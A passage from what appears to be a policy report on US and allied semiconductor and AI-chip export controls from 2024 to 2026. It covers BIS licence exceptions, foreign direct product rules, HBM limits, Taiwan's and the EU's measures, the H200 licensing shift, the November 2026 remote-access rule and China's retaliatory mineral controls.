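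BIS publishes the table on its website and updates it as partners adopt more controls. BIS's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) dates the first update to 5 September, the day before the rule took effect. Eight partners qualified for at least one item at the start. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), dated 2 December, lists fourteen: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia, Spain and the United Kingdom. South Korea and Taiwan were not among them.

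Whether an American company needed a licence depended on the item, the country and the date. From September it could ship a listed etching machine to Japan under the exception, but it needed a licence to send the same machine to the Netherlands until 2 December, when the Dutch became eligible. It needed a licence for South Korea throughout, though BIS would normally grant it. For an EUV mask, only Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom qualified. Japan did not qualify, even though its companies dominate the market for tools that write masks.

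A general licence from BIS let companies continue joint work on gate-all-around transistors with partners in a group of friendly countries, including some outside the table such as South Korea and Taiwan, if the work had begun by 6 September. The companies had to send BIS annual reports. They could also keep Chinese employees who already worked with the technology.

BIS adds a country to the table for License Exception IEC only once that country's own control is in place. This is a stricter requirement than in 2022, when BIS exempted some countries from its Russia rules because they had promised to adopt controls. However, the new requirement covers only technical parameters, so a partner has to control the same machine but can still approve sales that BIS would refuse.

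### The package of 2 December 2024

Three months later BIS again claimed jurisdiction over foreign companies' products. It said Chinese chipmakers were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology, or on components such as chips that no one could have made without it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment and a control on high-bandwidth memory. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Many of them were Chinese toolmakers.

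One of the new rules covers listed advanced equipment that the seller knows is going to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Like the earlier foreign direct product rules, it applies to machines made directly with certain American technology or in a plant whose essential equipment is based on that technology. It also applies to listed machines that contain a component from such a plant.

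This last provision is the broadest, because almost every modern machine contains a chip and BIS presumes that any chip was made with at least one American tool. A seller who finds even one chip in a listed machine must therefore assume that the rule covers the machine, unless further checks show otherwise. Replacing American parts no longer helps much, since a German or Korean chip was probably made with an American tool too.

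**Equipment for particular companies.** The other new rule covers a wider range of tools, including less advanced ones, if the sale involves a company marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List. BIS gave 16 entries this marking. It reviews license applications case by case if an unrestricted foreign product can do the same job, which reduces the risk of losing sales to a competitor for no benefit. This is close to Wolf's test that a control should not be counterproductive.

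Under the countrywide equipment rule, a company does not need an American licence if it ships from one of the countries in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024). Companies with Chinese owners cannot use this exemption. The list has 33 countries: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), a copy of the regulation stored in May 2026, lists the same countries.

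Five of the 38 governments on the exemption list for the Russia controls are missing from the equipment list: Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta, South Korea and Taiwan. Of these, only South Korea and Taiwan have large chip industries. Singapore, Israel and Malaysia were on neither list.

BIS explained that the exempt countries belonged to multilateral regimes and had the legal authority to control the key equipment. South Korea belongs to all four regimes, so its absence from the list more likely reflects a lack of legal authority or of willingness to use it. The list also includes countries such as Iceland and Luxembourg, which make few chip tools, if any, so a country's inclusion does not show that its government had already acted.

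The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported the day after the announcement that Japan and the Netherlands were expected to announce related controls in exchange for the exemption. Japan proposed new restrictions in January 2025, and the Netherlands extended its own that April.

### What an exemption is worth

Suppose a Dutch company and a South Korean company each make an etching machine of a listed type that contains an ordinary chip. To sell the machine to a factory in China, the Dutch company needs permission only from its own government, but the South Korean company needs a licence from BIS, whatever its own government thinks of the sale.

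South Korea can change this without joining the list of 33, because the rule also exempts companies in any country that has adopted equivalent controls on the machines in question. A government that restricts the same items itself therefore regains the right to decide on its own companies' sales. The Netherlands had done something similar in September 2024, when it listed ASML's older immersion machines and took over their licensing from the United States.

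The exemption can reward a country for adopting the American list much more easily than for applying it strictly. If the South Korean government copied both the list and the American policy of refusal, its companies would gain a more accessible licensing office and Seoul would gain a say, but the companies would sell no more machines than before. The exemption is worth more in sales to a government that plans to be more lenient than BIS, but the controls are meant to prevent such leniency.

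BIS also gave up some of its leverage by exempting 33 countries at once. A country already on the list gains no further benefit from the exemption by controlling more items or refusing more sales. Washington can only threaten to remove the country from the list. Legislation pending in Congress in 2026 takes this approach.

South Korea and Taiwan are in different positions under the rule for Footnote 5 companies, which distinguishes by both the place of shipment and the seller's headquarters:

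| Shipment to a Footnote 5 company | American licence needed for |
|---|---|
| from one of the 33 exempt countries, by a company without Chinese owners | generally nothing |
| from South Korea, by a South Korean company | only tools under code 3B993, and only if South Korea has no equivalent control |
| from Taiwan, by a Dutch or Japanese company | only tools under code 3B993 |
| from Taiwan, by a Taiwanese company | the full range of tools in the rule |

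Code 3B993 includes the older immersion lithography machines. South Korea receives this lighter treatment because BIS places it in a group of close partners that excludes Taiwan. A Dutch company with a warehouse in Taiwan therefore faces fewer restrictions under this rule than a Taiwanese company there.

### High-bandwidth memory

The new memory control affected South Korea more than any equipment rule. BIS had restricted AI processors since 2022 but not the HBM stacks beside them, and Chinese companies designing their own processors depended on imported stacks. The December rule covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2:

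bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A typical HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes per second and takes up roughly 120 square millimetres, so its density is

819 ÷ 120 = 6.8,

more than three times the limit. An ordinary DRAM chip for a personal computer scores below 0.1. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It chose density over total bandwidth so that companies could not avoid the control by using a larger number of smaller stacks, much as it had done with processors in 2023.

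The control applies only to memory stacks sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged a stack with a processor, the rules for the processor determine whether the product needs a licence. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial for Chinese companies and a presumption of approval for foreign-owned companies' operations in China. A licence exception also lets American and allied firms send less advanced stacks to trusted packaging plants in China if they keep track of every stack.

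BIS also changed its definition of an advanced DRAM factory. The old definition set a limit at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, but manufacturers could fit more memory into the same area without crossing it by redesigning the cells or stacking chips. The new definition uses memory cell area and memory per square millimetre, so it also covers factories that make HBM.

Samsung and SK hynix, which dominate the HBM market, use American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule for AI chips covers their HBM. That rule has no exemption for countries with equivalent controls, so even if South Korea adopted every American control on HBM, both companies would still need American licences to sell it to China. South Korea therefore has less reason to match this control than the equipment rules, and the United States has less need to ask it to.

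### The EU puts the blocked items on its common list

Separate national lists created a loophole inside the EU. Goods move freely between member states, so a company could send a machine from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. CSIS reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed to this loophole in 2024 and called for one set of EU controls. In May 2024, EU ministers discussed a Commission proposal for a legal framework that would let members adopt Wassenaar controls that Russia had vetoed.

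In September 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's control list to include items on which the regimes had not reached consensus. Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 took effect on 15 November 2025 and applies in all 27 member states. The additions include quantum computers, etching and deposition tools, EUV masks and scanning electron microscopes. The update also covers member states that had never adopted national controls, which matters because goods can pass through them even if they make no such equipment.

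Although the EU has a common control list, member states set their own licensing policies. National officials decide on each application, so one government may refuse a sale when another would have approved a similar one.

### Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC

Taiwan cannot join Wassenaar but applies similar control lists. Before 2025 it depended largely on American rules to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, as it did with Huawei in 2020.

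On 10 June 2025 the Taiwanese government added 601 entities, including Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries, to its list of restricted buyers. It cited arms proliferation and other national security concerns. The additions also included organisations from Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar and brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Officials drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries.

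Reports differ on what the listing restricts. Fortune (2025) wrote that Taiwanese companies needed approval to ship anything to the listed entities. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), which summarises the official statement, says they need a permit for controlled items. The narrower reading is probably safer. If it is right, Taiwan's list names Chinese companies, as the American Entity List does, but restricts ordinary goods less.

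Even the narrower version goes further than any control in Japan or the Netherlands. Taiwan named two of China's most important technology companies, and its own officials can enforce the restriction without waiting for BIS to discover a sale.

In June 2026 unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were still not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026). The government was considering new restrictions, but its leaders had expressed discomfort about limiting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* describes a plan for much tougher penalties.

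### Article 5.2 of the trade agreement

By then Taiwan had made a broader commitment to Washington. In February 2026 the two sides signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade through the offices that represent them in the absence of diplomatic relations. Its preamble expresses an intention to increase "bilateral alignment on economic and security matters", and Article 5.2 deals with export controls. The Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) finds that the agreement goes further than the export controls and investment screening Taiwan already had.

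In the same deal, the United States agreed to lower its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, while Taiwanese companies pledged at least $250 billion in investment (Yee, 2026, *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*). Unlike an exemption, which only changes which office licenses exports, a lower tariff can make up for lost sales because it benefits exporters throughout the economy, including many that sell nothing to Chinese chipmakers. It also ties export controls to a trade bargain, although Wolf and Weinstein had wanted to keep commercial aims out of their regime.

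Yee asks what "alignment" requires. Taiwan could adopt the American lists as they stood in February 2026, follow every later change, or restrict the same goods while keeping its own licensing policy. If Taiwan had to follow later changes, BIS would in effect be writing part of Taiwanese law, whereas members of the proposed regime would choose their controls together.

In August 2026 a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank urged the government to review companies that the United States had listed for export controls before 2022 and fill gaps in Taiwan's own list, but not to copy every American decision, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) reported in November that the economics ministry planned to go beyond company lists and align Taiwanese regulations with the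 American foreign direct product rule, so that Taiwan would not become a route for sending AI servers to China.

Such alignment could mean that Taiwan requires its own licence whenever the American rule covers a shipment from Taiwan, which would close a gap in domestic enforcement. More ambitiously, Taiwan could claim jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with Taiwanese technology, but no other partner makes such a claim. The first approach seems more likely because the aim is to stop transshipment.

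### The governments compared

The next table lists these measures. The dates for Britain, France, Spain, Italy and Canada come from CSIS's timeline, which includes both announcement dates and dates of entry into force. Germany's date is when BIS first recognised its controls, which were in place by then. The column on American treatment shows whether each country was eligible for License Exception IEC in December 2024 and exempt from the countrywide equipment rule in May 2026.

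| Government | Date | Main items | Destinations | Power over unlisted goods | American treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 2023; more in September 2024 | 23 types of chip tool; later electron microscopes and quantum computers | all, with easier licensing for trusted countries | weapons and some military uses | IEC for many items; exempt |
| Netherlands | September 2023; extended in 2024 and 2025 | immersion lithography, some deposition tools; later all IEC items | all outside the EU | weapons and some military uses; EU public security clause | IEC for all items; exempt |
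| United Kingdom | March 2024 | chip technology, quantum computers, 3D printing | all | weapons, and military uses in certain countries, including China | IEC for all items; exempt |
| France | February 2024 | advanced chip technology, quantum computers | all outside the EU | as for the Netherlands | IEC for many items; exempt |
| Spain | August 2024 | etching tools, electron microscopes, gate-all-around technology | all outside the EU | as for the Netherlands | IEC for many items; exempt |
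| Italy | July 2024 | chip and quantum technology | all outside the EU | as for the Netherlands | IEC for all items; exempt |
| Germany | by September 2024 | etching tools, electron microscopes, gate-all-around technology, quantum computers | all outside the EU | as for the Netherlands | IEC for many items; exempt |
| Canada | June 2024 | advanced chip technology, quantum computers | all | weapons of mass destruction | IEC for many items; exempt |
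| South Korea | no matching control recognised by BIS in December 2024 | regime lists | all | mainly weapons | no IEC; not exempt |
| Taiwan | June 2025 | controlled goods for 601 more entities | named buyers, including Huawei and SMIC | mainly weapons, plus its list of buyers | no IEC; not exempt |
| EU list | November 2025 | etching and deposition tools, EUV masks, electron microscopes, quantum computers | all outside the EU | no new powers | 25 of 27 members exempt |

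### Worldwide controls and controls on China

The measures in the table belong to two policies. Most of the European, Canadian and Japanese controls, like the American 900 series, restrict exports of a sensitive technology to every destination, or to every destination outside the EU, and officials decide which buyers are acceptable. These controls do what Wassenaar would have done if Russia had not objected.

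The American rules on AI chips, HBM and advanced factories, and the December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment, target China and a few other countries by name. Taiwan has taken a partly similar approach by naming Chinese companies.

A worldwide control can still have much the same effect on China as one that names it. BIS requires a licence to send a 900-series microscope to either Germany or China, but the German buyer qualifies for an exception and the Chinese buyer faces a presumption of denial. An ally that adopts the same entry can approve the sale to China, so the number of countries with matching lists is a poor measure of how much they keep from Chinese buyers.

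Governments also found some items easier to agree on than others. Quantum computers and gate-all-around technology were at an early stage in 2024, and few companies depended on selling them to China. By contrast, China bought about half of ASML's new chipmaking machines in the first half of that year. The fourteen partners' agreement on new technologies is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a broad ban on chipmaking equipment.

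Of the proposed regime's features, the group has come closest to achieving a shared list. Five partners qualified for every item in BIS's table by December 2024, and the EU has since extended many of the controls to all its members. License Exception IEC also makes trade among members easier, which the understanding with Japan and the Netherlands does not. However, the shared controls and the exception concern technologies that are sensitive everywhere, and the group has no common list of AI chips or of all the machines that the United States wants to keep from China.

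The group is much weaker on the other features. Most partners do not target named countries, and few can restrict exports of ordinary goods to particular companies except to prevent military uses. The arrangement does not require partners to make the same licensing decisions or to investigate violations together.

The group also lacks a charter or a standing body. Some experts cited by CSIS regard the licensing system as effectively a multilateral regime, but BIS alone maintains the table and judges whether another country's controls are equivalent. CSIS warned that Washington might return to extraterritorial rules if partners did not adopt matching controls. BIS returned to such rules in December 2024, while it was still adding countries to the table.

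## Controls on AI chips from the 2025 country tiers to the November 2026 rule

The governments that joined the United States in restricting etching machines and electron microscopes have mostly left AI chip sales to American rules. Washington has had less need for other governments to match its chip controls because American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips sold abroad. No Dutch or Japanese competitor can take over the Chinese customers that Nvidia and AMD give up.

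### Manufacturers, transit points and hosts

Other countries matter to the chip controls for different reasons: Taiwan makes most of the processors, South Korea makes most of the memory, and many sales run through trading hubs. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) cites figures from 2025 in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said the vast majority of these chips never enter the country. Billing sales through a third country is common in international trade, but it makes a chip's final destination harder to see.

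Malaysia and its neighbours also host data centres that buy American processors and rent out the computing power, and Chinese companies are among their customers. A factory cannot use a lithography machine remotely. Chips are also harder to track. ASML sells a few hundred lithography machines a year, each of which weighs many tonnes and depends on the company's engineers, while Nvidia ships millions of processors, several of which one person can carry.

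| | Chipmaking equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main sellers outside China | American, Dutch and Japanese companies | American companies |
| Who could replace lost American sales | allied toolmakers at first, Chinese ones later | Chinese designers such as Huawei |
| What Washington needs from other governments | matching export controls | customs checks, investigations, oversight of data centres |
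| Main ways around the controls | foreign suppliers, unlisted tools and parts | resale through third countries, foreign subsidiaries, remote rental |

An American control on chips can therefore work for some time without allied controls. In the long run, Chinese designers may replace the restricted chips with their own, and no agreement among allies could stop them.

### The three tiers of January 2025

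BIS tried to bring all these countries into one system with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while making it available to countries and companies that accepted its security conditions. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

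The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then eased that requirement by destination. Commentators described the result as three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 partners of the United States | no licence for companies based in these countries |
| 2 | most of the world | a national limit of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to 2027, with exceptions |
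| 3 | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | a presumption of denial |

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit for a second-tier country was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 processors.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards it.

Companies from the first tier could also apply for a status that let them build data centres in second-tier countries without a licence for each shipment. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the first tier and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. A Japanese cloud company with 100,000 H100s could have placed up to 7,000 of them in Malaysia and up to 25,000 across the second tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

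A second-tier government could also double its national limit by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. This came close to the "carrots" that Wolf wanted for members of the proposed regime, although the United States wrote the terms itself.

Sixteen of the 18 close partners, all but South Korea and Taiwan, were also among the 33 countries that BIS had exempted from its equipment rule six weeks earlier. BIS placed only ten EU members in the first tier. Fifteen of the other members, including Poland, were exempt from the equipment rule, so BIS trusted them to control chipmaking machines but limited how many AI chips they could buy. The European Commission objected publicly.

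SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, thought the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much. It expected the large American cloud companies to take over projects from smaller operators. It also expected more data centres to go to first-tier countries or the United States, and fewer to places such as Johor in Malaysia, which had planned very large ones.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports protests from industry and allied governments. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. In the meantime, it left the old rule's text in the regulations, which later caused confusion about what companies could sell.

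### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration was also deciding which chips companies could sell to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports of the H20, a processor designed to stay just below the 2023 limits, would need a licence. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its connections to other chips, which were not part of BIS's formulas. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

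In July the government reversed itself and promised Nvidia licences. A month later Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), the change applies to chips already on sale in the United States on 13 January 2026 with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

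The manufacturers' specifications show how closely these limits fit particular products:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Review for China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

The MI325X is under the limit by less than 1%. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20 and more than three times the threshold for requiring a licence under the 2022 and 2023 rules. BIS kept the licence requirement but became more willing to grant licences.

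The conditions in the Federal Register partly protect American buyers. A seller must show that exports to China will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers need. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. A seller that has shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, can ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau.

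Other conditions concern security. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and Chinese buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. According to the law firm Fenwick, a buyer also may not share the weights of a model trained on these chips (the numbers set during training) with anyone BIS has not been told about. Read literally, this would forbid Chinese developers from publishing the weights of such models for anyone to download, as several leading ones now do with their models.

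The US government also takes a share of the sales. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports a 25% tariff. The Constitution bars taxes on exports, but the government can charge an import duty when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing.

### Arguments for and against selling

BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) repeats President Trump's claim that the sales will strengthen national security. Supporters argue that revenue from China pays for American research, and that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch to Huawei's. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the second argument in 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Huawei would also lose customers whose money and experience could help it improve its chips.

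Opponents reply that the chips would help China catch up in AI itself. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Senate Democrats accused Trump of trading away national security, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy instead of leaving it to talks that included technology executives. The White House answered that the Biden administration had allowed critical technology to flow abroad.

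The effect of H200 sales depends largely on how many good processors China can make itself. If Chinese factories cannot meet demand, Huawei will sell everything it makes, and each imported H200 will add to China's total computing power without replacing a Huawei sale. The dependence argument is stronger when Chinese buyers can choose between domestic and imported chips. It also requires a supply they can rely on, and Washington's treatment of the H20 in 2025 gave them good reason to doubt American supply.

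So far the sales have been too small to settle the dispute. BIS granted licences in May 2026, but H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia said the licences had not attracted much interest. Chinese companies could still rent newer American chips abroad, so they had not necessarily lost interest in American chips.

The revenue share and the tariff weaken the American case to allies for export controls, because the US government earns money from the sales it licenses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes "mixed signals" in January 2026, when BIS eased restrictions on H200 sales while Congress considered stricter limits on renting chips remotely.

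### The guidance of 31 May 2026

Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries. BIS had required licences for such sales since late 2023, wherever the subsidiary operated. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the older requirements with a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS said it would not enforce that rule, sellers could argue that no requirement covered sales to a Chinese subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia.

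BIS rejected that reading in guidance it posted on 31 May 2026. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023". Liu (2026) found that trade lawyers also considered the guidance more of a clarification than a new restriction. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls.

A single anonymous chip industry source, cited by GMA Network, estimated that suppliers had shipped hundreds of thousands of processors through this gap in a year. If BIS's reading of the rules is correct, many of those shipments broke them. Even so, NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance let data centres keep using the chips and having them serviced.

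Chinese companies could also still rent chips abroad, a gap that BIS had acknowledged in 2023 but did not address until November 2026.

### A rule about remote access

BIS wrote in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power through a cloud service was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Gear Live reported that the Senate had not voted on its version by the summer, and cited a lawyer's view that the Commerce Department traditionally regulates goods in transit.

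The administration went ahead without the bill. On 16 November 2026 BIS released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule largely avoids the legal problem by regulating the chips in a data centre instead of customers' remote access to them. The export regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS can require a licence when a data centre takes on new customers, even if no chip moves.

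BIS issued the rule without prior public comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Four days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, a post he later returned to, over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Singapore and the United States were both investigating Megaspeed's purchases of American chips.

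The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule's text, not BIS, according to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Foreign governments that usually deal with BIS may wonder who can now negotiate changes.

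The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" or "AI", because an executive order requires the new term. The rule covers ordinary advanced AI processors and the servers that contain them, and the new term does not limit it to systems more capable than people.

Suppliers need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. BIS decides applications case by case.

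The limit is 12 million TPP, which corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

Large AI developers use far more than 12 million TPP, but that is enough for serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million processor-hours on 2,048 H800s, which took roughly two months. A cluster of 757 H800s would stay under the limit and could do the same work in about five months. The rule therefore acts more as a limit on the scale and speed of training abroad than as a ban.

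A customer could try to stay under the limit by dividing its work among several sites, but BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share work and data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster expects this definition to be a main subject of the public comments because many ordinary cloud companies connect their sites. The firm also notes that suppliers cannot rely on the de minimis rule if they know of a prohibited use.

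Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. All operators need to find out who ultimately owns their customers, including customers that rent through an intermediary.

**The exemption for recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that poorly designed restrictions can harm American interests. This exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but a company can often train a language model on the same processors that rank its videos. Suppliers faced the same difficulty with SMIC's older and newer factories.

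### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports (monthly, according to Stan).

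In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) expects this to create two classes of operator in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other foreign companies and easier terms for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But the exemption does not cover the data-centre licence. The next table shows how the two requirements combine when a data centre buys more B200s. In the second, fourth, fifth and sixth cases, it rents 1,000 of them, or 36 million TPP, to a Chinese AI developer.

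| Data centre | New licence requirement |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor, no Chinese customers | for shipments to Malaysia |
| Malaysian company in Johor, Chinese developer as customer | for shipments to Malaysia and for the data centre's use |
| American company in Johor, no Chinese customers | none, but the supplier reports |
| American company in Johor, Chinese developer as customer | for the data centre's use |
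| French company in France, Chinese developer as customer | for the data centre's use |
| Any company in the United States, Chinese developer as customer | none, because nobody exports the chips |

The last case is a striking omission. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American authorities can inspect such a site more easily than one in Johor, but its computing power is just as useful to the Chinese company.

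The French case depends on a part of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS kept. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips once applied only to certain destinations and to companies from arms-embargoed countries, but according to Morrison Foerster it now applies worldwide. A British-designed chip made in Taiwan with American equipment therefore falls under American jurisdiction even when it is shipped to a French buyer. The shipment may not need a licence, but BIS can require one if the buyer's data centre serves Chinese developers.

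### Chip factories and the threats to governments

BIS also tightened its rules for foundries and packaging companies. In 2024, chips that TSMC had made for a Chinese designer turned up in Huawei's AI processors. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre processor unless they could show otherwise. They could do so if, for example, BIS trusted the designer or a reliable packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had too few transistors.

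The November 2026 rule removes some of these options for designers in countries where importing AI chips requires a US licence. A Singaporean company that designs a 5-nanometre network chip, for instance, now has fewer ways to convince TSMC that its product is harmless. BIS wanted oversight of companies that might use factories in third countries to make AI processors, but the rule also burdens designers with no connection to China.

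In the rule, the Commerce Department warns governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips, lower their status in the American export control system, or put companies on the Entity List. Import restrictions are an unusual penalty for weak enforcement of another country's law, and they could hurt industries unrelated to chips.

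Companies reacted within weeks, without Malaysia or Singapore having to pass a new law. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Some operators with Chinese customers were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

### Unilateral rules applied through other countries

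The chip controls are unilateral rather than plurilateral. BIS chooses the chips, the limits and the countries, and it decides licence applications even when a foreign company sells to another foreign company. The rule on data centres applies "wherever located" and apparently gives allies no way to take over the licensing as the Netherlands did for ASML's older machines.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have moved somewhat closer to the proposed regime by giving companies from 18 partners privileges abroad and rewarding other governments for aligning their controls. Under the 2026 rule, a Japanese cloud company in Malaysia needs a licence in cases where its American competitor does not. Allies who already suspected Washington of favouring its own firms can cite this exemption for American companies as an example.

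Taiwan and Singapore are more complicated cases, but they do not change the overall conclusion. Taiwan has restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC under its own law and may align its rules with the American ones. Singapore's government says it does not enforce other countries' export controls but does act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. It helped BIS inspect Megaspeed in June 2025. According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators gave it little help with its own inquiries.

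Washington could still exert pressure quickly, as the halted shipments showed, because it controls the supply of a product that no ally can replace. It has less control over chips after delivery. The host country controls customs records, company registers and search warrants, and a government threatened with import restrictions may cooperate only as far as it must. Tham reports that Singapore and the United States agreed on 17 November to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. An agreement that exchanged easier licensing for regular inspections would make the chip controls partly negotiated, although BIS would still decide who receives the chips.

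## China's retaliation and its laws against compliance, 2023 to 2026

China answered the chip controls with export controls of its own. Its companies dominate the supply of several metals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need, so Beijing could threaten any country that followed Washington. Allied governments faced this risk in addition to the sales their toolmakers would lose.

### From gallium to rare earths

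On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its order on chipmaking equipment, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium from August. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, used in radar and power chips, and much of its germanium, used in fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses. Like the Japanese and Dutch controls, the rule covered every destination and named no country. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, but shipments resumed once China began granting licences. In September 2024 China added antimony, which manufacturers use in ammunition and flame retardants.

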